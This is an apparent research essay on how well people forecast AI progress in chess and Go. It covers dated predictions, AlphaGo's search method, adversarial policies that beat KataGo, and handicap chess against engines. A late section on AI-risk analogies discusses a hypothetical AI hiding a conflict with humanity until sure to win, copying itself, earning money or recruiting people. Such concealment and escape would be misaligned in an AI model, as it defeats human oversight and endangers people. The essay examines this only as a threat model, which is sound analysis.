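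Some of the disagreement came from what counted as winning. One participant in the 1993 discussion guessed that a machine would first beat the champion in a single game in 1996 and in a match in 2020. The first guess was right and the second was 23 years too late. Another thought a match would never happen because no champion who had already lost a game to a machine would agree to play one, but Kasparov did agree. A third had bet in 1985 that a program would reach a rating of 2400 by the end of 1990. He won with about a year to spare, then staked his winnings on a machine reaching world-champion strength by the end of 1995. Deep Blue won its match about sixteen months after that deadline.

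### How much speed was worth

Hsu and colleagues extrapolated from speed instead of time. Programs had gained about 200 rating points for each extra half-move (a move by one side) they searched ahead, and each extra half-move meant examining about six times as many positions. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second and played at a level of about 2600. Its successor would examine a billion, about 1,300 times as many. Since 6⁴ is 1,296, it could search four more half-moves, which would add 800 points and raise the rating to about 3400. Kasparov's record was then about 2900 on the same scale. They expected the new machine to win "perhaps as soon as 1992".

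They were five years too early, mostly because the machine took longer to build than they had planned. They had also overestimated how much speed would improve its play. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second, which by their rule should have given it a rating of about 3200. A player rated 300 points above Kasparov should score about five points out of six against him, but Deep Blue scored 3½. Six games are too few to measure a rating precisely, but there were earlier signs of diminishing returns. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, had run matches between versions of it that searched to different depths. Above a rating of about 2000, each extra half-move of depth improved the rating less than the one before.

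After the match, Levy (1997) compared two decades of predictions with two extrapolations, one based on search speed and the other on the yearly improvement in ratings. He placed Deep Blue among the world's top four players, along with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, but did not claim it was clearly the strongest. The extrapolations therefore forecast a machine as good as the champion, which is not quite the same as a machine winning a particular match.

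An extrapolation can also look better than it was. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) attributed the rise of chess machines to a few good ideas and a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore. By his estimate, they reached the champion's level with about 3% of the computing power of a human brain. He took this as support for his general method of forecasting AI from computing power, arguing that Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with 3% efficiency. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and almost any result would fit the method if the forecaster could choose the percentage afterwards.

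### "A hundred years" for Go

When Deep Blue won, Go programs were still very weak. In 1997 the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told the *New York Times*, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" (quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*). Hut added that it might take even longer, and that a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat every existing program within a few months.

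Hut was right that the Go programs of the day were far weaker than good human players. A weaker Go player can receive a handicap of extra stones on the board at the start. At the end of 1997, three young Taiwanese trainees each gave the leading program, Handtalk, eleven stones, and one of them still won. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* collects such games. Hut's mistake was to assume that a large gap would take a long time to close, and AlphaGo beat Lee 19 years later.

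Levy correctly predicted that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994. He then repeatedly predicted that a program would reach the world champion's level in about 2035. He gave two reasons. A Go player has 361 possible first moves and a chess player only 20, so a program that looks ahead has far more to examine. Strong Go players also often can't explain why one position is better than another, beyond saying that the stones have "better shape", so programmers could not write their knowledge into a program.

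In early 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, he wrote, "Well, I was wrong." He had identified a real difficulty, but he assumed that a program could gain expert judgement only if experts put it into words. AlphaGo instead learned from records of experts' games, and then by playing against itself.

A 2012 book on reinforcement learning made a similar mistake about method. According to its closing chapter, this kind of trial-and-error learning would probably not be much use in Go, because it was hard to learn an accurate value function, a rule that estimates how good a position is. Search and sampling worked better. But the chapter also suggested looking for ways to learn value functions that were accurate and fast to compute. In its match four years later, AlphaGo combined search with a neural network that had learned such a function.

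### A show of hands

In June 2012 the ACM celebrated the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, and some 33 winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, were due to attend. During a panel discussion, the moderator asked the audience when a computer would beat the best people at Go and called out time spans in ten-year steps, starting with the longest. When he reached "less than ten years", one man stood up, and people laughed. He was right, as a computer did so less than four years later.

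The show of hands was a poor survey, because some people seem to have understood "90 years" as "within 90 years" and others as "about 90 years from now", and many never raised a hand. Thompson had also just told the audience that nearly everyone at a computer chess championship around 1980 had been too optimistic about chess, and he had given a very pessimistic opinion about Go. The audience was still too pessimistic overall. The man who stood up had the right date, but he explained his answer by mentioning progress in the analysis of facial expressions, which had nothing to do with AlphaGo's success.

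A Go player could have made a better forecast that month with simple arithmetic. The program Zen had reached 5 dan on a popular Go server, a strong amateur level less than five handicap stones below the best professionals. Go programs had been improving by roughly one stone a year, so on that trend they would match the best professionals in about 2017. But the people who published this calculation did so after the event, when it was easy to choose the right trend.

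In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would overtake people in four years. Brundage (2016) points out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that he was only one year off.

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, whose Go program Crazy Stone was among the best in the world, told *Wired* that it would take maybe ten years for a machine to win at Go, though he added that he didn't like to make predictions. His estimate was eight years too late. This error is more serious than Hut's because Coulom was predicting the near future of a field he knew thoroughly.

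### Was AlphaGo ahead of schedule?

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games in October 2015, and DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, said he had not expected such a result for another five to ten years. Lee Sedol, a far stronger player than Fan, had heard that the program was surprisingly good but was "confident that I can win at least this time". He lost to AlphaGo 4–1 in March 2016.

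The day before the match with Lee began, Brundage argued that AlphaGo was at most a few years early, mainly because it used so much hardware. DeepMind had tested versions of AlphaGo on different numbers of processors. The smallest, with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. More hardware alone raised the program's rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, the difference between an amateur and a professional.

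Go programs had already begun to improve quickly with neural networks in the months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, while one or two people at Facebook had built a rival program. So part of the apparent leap came from comparing a large, well-funded project with small ones.

Brundage also denied that experts had agreed Go would take a long time, because he knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what they thought. In early 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, who had essentially solved one form of poker by computer, how long it would take to build a superhuman Go program, and Bowling said five years at most. At a gathering around that time, specialists in game AI generally agreed that a determined effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

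He forecast the match the same way. He extended the relation between hardware and rating to the longer thinking time AlphaGo would have, and found that this might bring it to about Lee's level even without better algorithms. DeepMind was also improving the algorithms, so he gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning.

Brundage makes a strong case against the claim that AlphaGo came decades early, but his case is weaker evidence that forecasters could have predicted the year. Progress in Go had slowed shortly before 2015, and he concedes that Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had redone his forecast then. To adjust for hardware and effort in advance, a forecaster would also have needed to know that Google would pay for them.

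Extrapolating a trend also relies on people continuing to find new methods. From about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info, faster processors did little to improve Go programs, because the programs could not use the extra power. Large numbers of processors became useful after programs adopted a new search method, which plays out many sample games and concentrates on the moves that do best. Neural networks followed in late 2014. The extrapolations of 2011 and 2012 worked because these networks arrived in time. The record of program strength is also rough, since it combines several rating systems and programs run on hardware ranging from a laptop to AlphaGo's cluster.

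The table compares the dated forecasts with the matches of 1997 and 2016.

| Forecaster | Made in | Basis | Predicted year | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chess** | | | | |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Opinion | 1967 | 30 years too early |
| Levy | 1986 | Trend in ratings | 1994 | 3 years too early |
| Median at Edmonton | 1989 | Opinion | About 2000 | 3 years too late |
| Levy | 1989 | Opinion | 2014 | 17 years too late |
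| Deep Thought's builders | 1990 | Speed | 1992 | 5 years too early |
| Hyatt | 1993 | Opinion | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years too late |
| **Go** | | | | |
| Hut | 1997 | Opinion | 2097 or later | At least 81 years too late |
| Levy | After 1994 | Opinion | About 2035 | 19 years too late |
| Yamashita | 2011 | Trend in strength | 2015 | 1 year too early |
| Coulom | 2014 | Opinion | About 2024 | 8 years too late |
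| Bowling | 2015 | Opinion | 2020 at the latest | None |

All three extrapolations were slightly early, by no more than five years. They were made when machines were already fairly strong, so they did not have to extend far into the future. Nobody could have made such an extrapolation in 1957, when machines had no chess ratings, and anyone forecasting an ability that AI has not yet begun to show has the same problem.

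### What people thought a win would mean

A forecaster could also get the date right but misjudge what the victory would show. If chess contained the essence of intelligence, as some early researchers thought, a machine champion would mean that general AI was close. By 1990, Hsu and colleagues thought a match with Kasparov would show whether many engineers working together could outdo one exceptional person, not whether machines can think. Marsland and Wilkins (1991), in *IJCAI 1991 Panel*, proposed that AI researchers consider what chess still had to do with their aims, now that computers had reached grandmaster level.

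After 1997 many people transferred the same hope to Go. The *New York Times* article that quoted Hut suggested that a computer victory at Go would be a sign that AI was starting to become "as good as the real thing". But when AlphaGo won, it could play only Go. Brundage described such results as progress on general methods for building narrow systems, and warned that this was not the same as progress towards general systems.

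The opposite mistake was to dismiss a win because the machine did not think like a person. McCarthy's disappointment with brute force was reasonable if the goal was to understand the human mind. But human champions still lost, and his disappointment would have been a bad reason to expect machines to stop improving.

### Why famous misses are a biased sample

People remember Simon's forecast of ten years for chess and Hut's of a hundred for Go because they were so wrong. Averbakh, Yamashita and Bowling came much closer, but few people quote them. When AlphaGo beat Fan, Smithsonian magazine wrote that the win had come "a hundred years or so ahead of schedule", a figure based only on the guess of Hut, an astrophysicist.

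Muehlhauser found the same problem in forecasts of human-level AI. In a widely used collection of 65 such forecasts, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Contractors for MIRI compiled the collection and may have found mostly forecasts that were easy to find. Muehlhauser therefore warned against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the collection.

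He also found that people exaggerate old forecasts when they retell them. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and writers often repeat the line as a prediction of human-level AI. But in the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Simon and Newell, by contrast, published their chess forecast under their own names and worded it clearly.

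Doubters may also have left fewer records. Most early AI papers contain no forecast, and Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, who had proposed the basic design of chess programs, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% thought human-level AI was more than fifty years away and only 27% expected it within twenty. Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed the optimists after studying the subject for less than 15 hours, but probably not after more than 40.

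The Edmonton poll avoids some of these problems, because 43 people answered the same question before anyone knew the result. But they were forecasting only eight years ahead, about a game they knew well, and people who thought computer chess was hopeless were unlikely to attend the computer chess championship where the poll was taken.

Even a complete list of forecasts would be hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* examined past forecasting exercises and found that most were too vague to check or did not say how confident the forecasters were. Forecasts about games are mostly clear enough to check, but they still tend to leave out the forecaster's confidence. When Coulom said "maybe ten years", he could have been sure that a win within two years was impossible, or he could have given it a one-in-five chance. If he gave it a one-in-five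 chance, AlphaGo's victory in 2016 hardly counts against his forecast.

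## How well did people foresee the way the machines would play?

Someone could have predicted the year of AlphaGo's victory without having any idea how it would play, so its moves and those of later engines test Vinge's principle more directly.

AlphaGo's early games gave little indication of how it would later play. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, its play against Fan Hui in October 2015 looked familiar and human-like, which kept expectations low for the match against Lee Sedol. In the second game of that match, AlphaGo made a move that shocked people who knew Go well. In the fourth, Lee made a move that AlphaGo had given a very low probability.

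### How AlphaGo chose a move

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so a program can't examine every continuation and has to choose which moves to consider and how far to look ahead. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo used a separate neural network for each choice.

AlphaGo's policy network estimates how likely a strong human player is to choose each legal move. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an internet Go server and tested it on positions it had not seen. Its first choice matched the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. Small gains in this accuracy made AlphaGo much stronger.

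The value network estimates who will win from a given position. To train it, DeepMind first improved a copy of the policy network by playing it against earlier versions of itself. The improved copy then played 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned from one position in each.

A tree search combines the two networks. AlphaGo simulates many continuations from the current position, and at each step of a simulation it picks the move with the highest score:

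score = Q + c × P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move so far, and N is the number of those simulations. P is the policy network's probability for the move, and c is the same for every move in the position. The search therefore first tries moves that look natural to people, but their bonus shrinks each time it returns to them.

When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it with the value network and also plays out the rest of the game using a faster, cruder policy. It averages the two results and updates Q for every move that led there. At the end of the search, it plays the move it tried in the most simulations.

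Suppose the policy network gives one move a probability of 50% and another a probability of 1 in 10,000, and both otherwise look equally good. The search will try the first move about 5,000 times before it tries the second. If the second then turns out well, its estimated value rises and the search returns to it more often. AlphaGo can therefore play a move even when its policy network gave a very low probability that a person would play it.

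DeepMind also tried guiding the search with the improved copy of the policy network, but the original, which imitated people, worked better. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose from a more varied set of promising moves. So AlphaGo began each search by predicting what a person would do, and departed from that prediction when another move did better in the simulations.

### Move 37

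On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one) on the fifth line from the edge. A Google Arts & Culture exhibit includes the comment that the move "goes against all conventional teaching". After the match, Google wrote that, based on its data, the chance of a human playing it was 1 in 10,000.

This figure estimates how likely a human was to play the move, not how likely AlphaGo was to play it, which also depended on the search. Anyone who tried to predict AlphaGo by asking what a strong human would do was therefore almost certain to be wrong here.

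The figure is also less exact than it sounds. The network's first choice matched the human player's move 57% of the time, but that doesn't establish that people play moves rated at 1 in 10,000 exactly that often. The network had also learned from games on an internet server, where few players were as strong as Lee.

Such unlikely moves may not be rare when taken together. If 200 of the legal moves in a position each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, a person will play one of them 2% of the time. Most would probably be mistakes. Move 37 was remarkable because a very strong player had chosen it and it seemed to work.

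The move's contribution to the win is uncertain. Google DeepMind calls it "pivotal", but *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post from the week of the match, cites expert commentary that put Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. The post describes the move as a blow to Lee in human terms, and says he seemed to stumble later because he was short of time. AlphaGo's evaluation reportedly gave it a steady advantage in the last quarter of the game. Human experts may be wrong when they disagree with a stronger program about who is winning, and in 2016 there was no player stronger than AlphaGo who could check the assessments.

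### Move 78

Lee lost the first three games but won the fourth. On move 78 of that game, he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the middle of the board. Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, the same as for move 37. WGBH's *After Three Losses Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) reported that the move impressed the commentators, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of the AlphaGo team, said the program made a mistake on its next move.

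That low estimate may explain AlphaGo's mistake. In the forum discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Uberdude, a strong amateur, reasoned that AlphaGo would have spent few of its simulations on the wedge before Lee played it, and so would have had little earlier analysis to build on when choosing its reply. A search that starts from likely human moves can be slow to find a surprising one, whether it is the program's turn or its opponent's.

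The stronger player did not foresee the weaker player's move and lost the game as a result. Vinge's principle doesn't rule this out, but the episode is a reason not to assume that a superhuman system has anticipated everything its opponents might do.

The wedge may have worked only because the opponent was AlphaGo. The later Go engine KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after it, according to AI Sensei's review of the game, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020).

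### How often do engines play the expected move?

Two famous moves are weak evidence about the thousands of others. Chess offers better data, because people have played more than a billion recorded games online. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) measured how often engines choose the same move as amateurs. They used nine sets of about 500,000 positions each. Each set came from games between players of similar strength, and together the sets covered ratings from 1100 to 1900. They left out the first moves of each game and any moves that a player made in a hurry.

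Stockfish, a conventional engine, matched the amateurs' moves 33–41% of the time. Leela is modelled on AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Leela's strongest version matched the amateurs' moves at most 46% of the time, so if they had guessed that it would play the move they chose themselves, they would have been right no more often than that.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also built Maia, a set of programs that predict the move an amateur of a given rating is most likely to make. The table compares these predictions with the moves players and engines chose.

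| Comparison | Same move |
|---|---|
| Strong Stockfish and amateurs | Up to 41% |
| Strong Leela and amateurs | Up to 46% |
| Strong Leela and strong Stockfish | 47% |
| Maia, imitating 1900-rated players, and strong Stockfish | 46% |
| Maia, imitating 1900-rated players, and real 1900-rated players | 53% |
| Maia, imitating 1900-rated players, and strong Leela | 63% |

Two engines that both play far better than amateurs agreed on a move less than half the time. So an engine that departs from a person's choice has not necessarily seen something the person could not see. Many chess positions have several good moves, and engines with different designs choose differently among them. Leela and Maia both matched people more often in positions where one move was clearly best, such as when a player can recapture a piece.

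More surprisingly, Maia's guess at a typical 1900-rated player's move matched strong Leela's move 63% of the time but the players' own moves only 53% of the time, so in this case the superhuman engine was easier to predict than the amateurs. The typical move is often good, and it leaves out the mistakes that individual amateurs make. But Leela and Maia have similar networks, which probably raises their agreement, and Maia was much worse at predicting Stockfish.

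Leela also became easier to match as it improved. Its weakest tested version matched amateurs at most 26% of the time, and later versions reached 31%, 37%, 40% and 46%. Over this range, then, the program's next move did not become harder to predict as the program got stronger. A poor player can go wrong in many ways, but people can often find the reasons for good moves. The trend need not continue, since three of the stronger versions of Stockfish matched people at almost the same rate despite considerable differences in strength.

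Better players match engines somewhat more often. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) divided online players into three groups by skill. The engines it tested matched the lowest group on about 36–40% of moves, the middle group on 38–44%, and the highest on 41–49%. The highest group, labelled "Master", consists of strong online players in general, not grandmasters. If the trend continues, grandmasters might match an engine about half the time, but this is a guess.

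All these positions come from games between people, many of whom had only a few minutes for the whole game. A careful forecaster with more time could probably do better. Games between two engines may reach stranger positions, where a person's first guess would be worse.

### Beaten by a weak player

People also failed to foresee how badly a superhuman engine could play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine. The program played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could also query KataGo's network on any position, but had no access to the network's internal numbers.

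The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search, and training the attacker took only 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked this tactic and trained another attacker.

The second attacker found a different weakness. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo fails to protect the ring and loses all of it at once. The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It still won 95.7% of games when KataGo used enough search to be much stronger than any person.

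Yet the attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. The Elo formula would give it almost no chance against KataGo, because it puts all players on a single scale, where anyone who beats the best players should also beat the worst. The actual results go in a circle, since amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. A forecast that the more capable player will win is reliable only against the kinds of opponent that player's rating is based on.

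A human expert learned the attack and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a strong Go program. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs, so they shared KataGo's flaw.

KataGo's developer began adding examples of the attack to its training in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The versions of KataGo trained against attacks did well against the original attacker, but new attackers beat them. The table gives win rates for the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with 64 simulations per move.

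| KataGo's defence | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None against rings (2022) | No search | 100% |
| None against rings (2022) | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| None against rings (2022) | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on examples (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on examples (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

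In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues took turns training an attacker to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the attacker. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all but the latest attacker. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 81% of its games using another version of the ring. People find all these versions about equally easy to handle, but training KataGo against one did not prepare it well for the next.

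The third defence used a different type of neural network from KataGo's, but the ring attack still worked. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn to exploit a mistake that all the copies share.

Researchers also found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. An attack exploiting this weakness won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo used 512 simulations per move.

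Specialists knew that some weaknesses must exist, because nobody can compute perfect play in Go. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, which describes an experiment with KataGo, lists blind spots for unusual shapes among the weaknesses of modern Go programs. But Wang and colleagues had expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit, because it had trained by playing against an opponent that was trying to win. Specialists could not have predicted how simple the weaknesses would be or how often they would decide games.

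The failure to foresee the ring attack differs from the failure to foresee move 37. Amateurs can understand the attack and learn to defend against it, so recognising the mistake doesn't require superhuman intelligence. The mistake was hard to find among all the possible games, and ordinary play against strong opponents gave people little reason to look for it.

### What people learned from the machines

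Some of AlphaGo's strange behaviour made sense once people considered its goal. In the match with Lee, it sometimes played moves that looked slack, giving up points for no obvious reason. Human players usually judge a position by counting points, but AlphaGo was maximising its probability of winning, so a safe win by half a point was better than a risky win by twenty. In *Go Lives*, an interview by Lantz, the Go teacher Nate Morse explains that the later program KataGo doesn't play this way because it also takes the expected score into account.

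Professionals began to play differently too. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, the players made better decisions and more often played moves not seen before in the recorded games. These new moves became better on average. Since a Go program judged the quality, part of the improvement may reflect players coming to agree with such programs. It is also hard to tell from the data whether players were copying a machine or finding new ideas after a machine had discredited the old ones.

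Tang and colleagues cite a chess study in which Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that went beyond existing human knowledge. Schut's team showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four then did better on new positions. Four people are too few to establish how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can be taught, but the result is evidence that some of it was unfamiliar rather than beyond human understanding.

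An apparent mistake can also be deliberate. Morse studied a game that KataGo played against itself and thought it had overlooked a clever tactic 50 moves ahead. The record of its calculations showed that it had found the tactic and allowed it anyway, apparently because every alternative made it easier for the opponent to win by a point. Morse had misjudged the choice from the moves alone, but he could understand it once he had the record.

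In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, used this kind of study in a three-game match against KataGo. He received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Before the match, people in the Go world thought even one win would be a success, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin lost the first game and won the other two, by 4½ and 11½ points.

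KataGo opened the first game with a very unusual move. Shin took this as a sign that it was using a special mode for exploiting weaker opponents, and played too defensively. He then overcorrected by starting a fight, which he lost. According to Morse, that mode was switched off. The surprise hurt Shin mainly because he misinterpreted it.

In the second game, he chose a long, complicated opening sequence that filled much of one corner. He had memorised the correct replies from KataGo's analysis, and the sequence left less of the board open for surprises. In the third, he avoided fights and gave up a few points to keep the position simple. He steered the game towards positions where an unexpected move could do less damage, so he did not have to predict each of KataGo's moves. This plan depended on the large lead that his handicap gave him at the start.

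Shin did not use the ring attack. Morse says its most obvious versions no longer work, because KataGo has trained on them, but believes that many other weaknesses remain. This is consistent with the results of Tseng and colleagues, whose successful attackers had to find new versions.

People could have foreseen more of the machines' play than the famous moves suggest. In the chess data, a typical 1900-rated player's move matches a strong engine's between 46% and 63% of the time, and some of the mismatches are between moves of similar value. Nobody has measured how many of the other mismatches depend on something people could not have worked out beforehand.

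Morse attributes the remaining gap to judgement. In his opinion, Shin calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo did in all three games, but often could not tell which of two resulting positions was better. Players can look up KataGo's evaluation afterwards and sometimes find a reason for it, but during a game they have to judge the position themselves.

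## Do the lessons from games carry over to more general AI?

Writers on AI risk often reason from chess to superintelligence. An amateur can't predict a strong engine's moves but can be sure of losing to it. If a superintelligence outclassed everyone by as much, people should expect to lose any conflict with it, without being able to foresee how. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, titotal attributes a version of this argument to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety: "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

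The argument assumes that the world is enough like a game for skill to decide the result, and that both sides start with similar resources. It also assumes that AI will go well past the human range of ability, as chess programs did. How long that takes affects whether people would have time to prepare.

### What games leave out

A more capable agent acting in the world would be harder to predict than a chess engine, because chess has fixed rules, while nobody has a complete list of the actions available in the world.

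Everyone also knows that a chess program is trying to win. If people don't know an AI's goal, they can't be sure of the outcome either.

Chess players can see the whole position, whereas most real decisions rely on incomplete information. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who describe poker and warfare as both learnable and very uncertain. The best decisions reliably improve the chance of success but can still fail. Suppose an agent's skill gives it a 60% chance of winning each of 101 independent contests. It has about a 98% chance of winning most of them, but only a 60% chance of success if everything depends on one contest.

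Chaos limits skill too. The same paper quotes the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty builds up the further ahead one predicts, until extra computing power no longer helps. Weather is the standard example, because small measurement errors grow with time. If the error in a forecast doubled every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten days. A superintelligence would face the same limit, so its long, delicate plans could fail as people's do. But an agent that can keep adjusting doesn't need a long forecast, just as a driver can reach the right town without predicting the traffic an hour ahead.

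The last difference is that games allow far more practice. AlphaGo could learn from 30 million games against itself, but nobody can rehearse a war or an election 30 million times, and a simulation helps only if it is accurate. A superintelligence would therefore probably have its largest lead over people in work where it can practise and check its results easily, such as mathematics and programming. Its lead in politics might be much smaller, at least at first.

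A stronger agent has more ways to surprise people in the real world than in a chess game, and also more ways to fail. For both reasons, people can't predict that it will defeat them as reliably as a chess player can predict losing to a stronger opponent.

### Playing without a queen

Chess players of unequal strength sometimes even the game by removing some of the stronger player's pieces. titotal, whose rating is about 1100, tried this against the engine Stockfish, rated about 3550. In an even game, the Elo formula gives titotal roughly one chance in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten.

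titotal used a simple method, which was to avoid leaving pieces unprotected and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9, the game starts at 39 points against 30. If the players exchange all their knights and bishops, it becomes 27 against 18, and the extra queen matters more.

Smaller handicaps helped much less. titotal won two games out of four when Stockfish started without its bishops. When Stockfish started without a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one, and needed about 30 more to win one.

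An advantage in resources can therefore cancel an enormous difference in skill, but how large it must be depends on the opponent. Stockfish was not designed to start a game without a queen, whereas Leela's developers have trained versions of their engine for handicap play, using opponents based on Maia, the programs that imitate human players. These versions learned which mistakes people tend to make.

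The results differ widely. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimates that Leela without a rook plays at about 2300 to 2500. titotal's results suggest around 1700 or 1800 for Stockfish with the same handicap, although one win and one draw in 50 games give only a rough estimate. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman reports Leela's three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess. Nakamura lost 14–2 when Leela started without a knight and 9½–4½ when it started without a rook. Leela drew the match it played without its queen, but that match was played even faster, which favours the machine.

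These results were hard to foresee. The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI* valued each pawn's worth of material at about 200 rating points. It concluded that losing a queen would reduce AlphaZero's rating from about 3500 to 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably crush it. Nakamura is far stronger than a 2500-rated grandmaster, yet he only drew with Leela. The forecast may still be right for slow games, in which people have time to check for mistakes.

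A big enough handicap outweighs Leela's skill. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess eventually beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. The post warns that Leela's online results probably overstate its strength, because people who keep winning tend to stop or choose a smaller handicap.

Players also have to know how to use their advantage. titotal quotes the grandmaster Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth around a thousand rating points to an International Master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. As a child, titotal often lost to a parent who played without a queen. People would control the power stations, the chip factories and the armies at the start of a conflict with an AI, but this would help only if they understood which of these mattered and acted in time.

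titotal thinks that secrecy, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side. On the other hand, an AI that people discovered early might face all the world's armed forces while still depending on people for electricity. A reader objected that a capable AI would not reveal the conflict until it was sure to win. Handicap chess can't test this objection, because both players know they are playing and no piece can change sides. The engine can regain a queen only by getting a pawn across the board, whereas an AI might copy itself, earn money or persuade people to help it.

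### How long does the human range take to cross?

If Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right that the "village idiot" and Einstein are close together on the scale of possible minds, AI should cross the range of human ability quickly. Games are the best place to check this because there are long records of both human and machine playing strength.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) finds that AI took about 49 years to cross this range. A 1957 program had a rating of about 800, the level of a beginner. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list, above the highest rating any person has achieved. The starting figure comes from a graph by Moravec that gives no source. Counting Deep Blue's 1997 victory as the end of the range gives 40 years, which is still slow.

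Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the range of human ability, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). They were better than human beginners by 1987 at the latest and reached the top human level in 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. In an earlier article, *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), Grace wrote that backgammon took about two decades, and that machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be moving gradually through the human range. The exceptions were mostly easy or narrow tasks, such as arithmetic.

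The chess figures count against Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view of how wide the human range is, but they support a related claim, that nothing special stops machines at the human level. The best programs gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when they reached 3558. The ratings come from different sources and are only roughly comparable, but they show no sign that progress slowed once programs had no stronger human players to learn from.

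Grace gives reasons why general AI might cross the range of human ability faster. Chess programs gained only about 30 to 60 points from each doubling of hardware. Brain size and intelligence are weakly correlated in people, and Grace calculates very roughly that doubling a brain's size would add about 300 points if the same relation held for much larger brains. An AI that worked more like a brain might then gain much more from each increase in hardware than chess programs did. Because the calculation extends a correlation among ordinary people to brains twice the normal size, it is a reason for uncertainty rather than an estimate.

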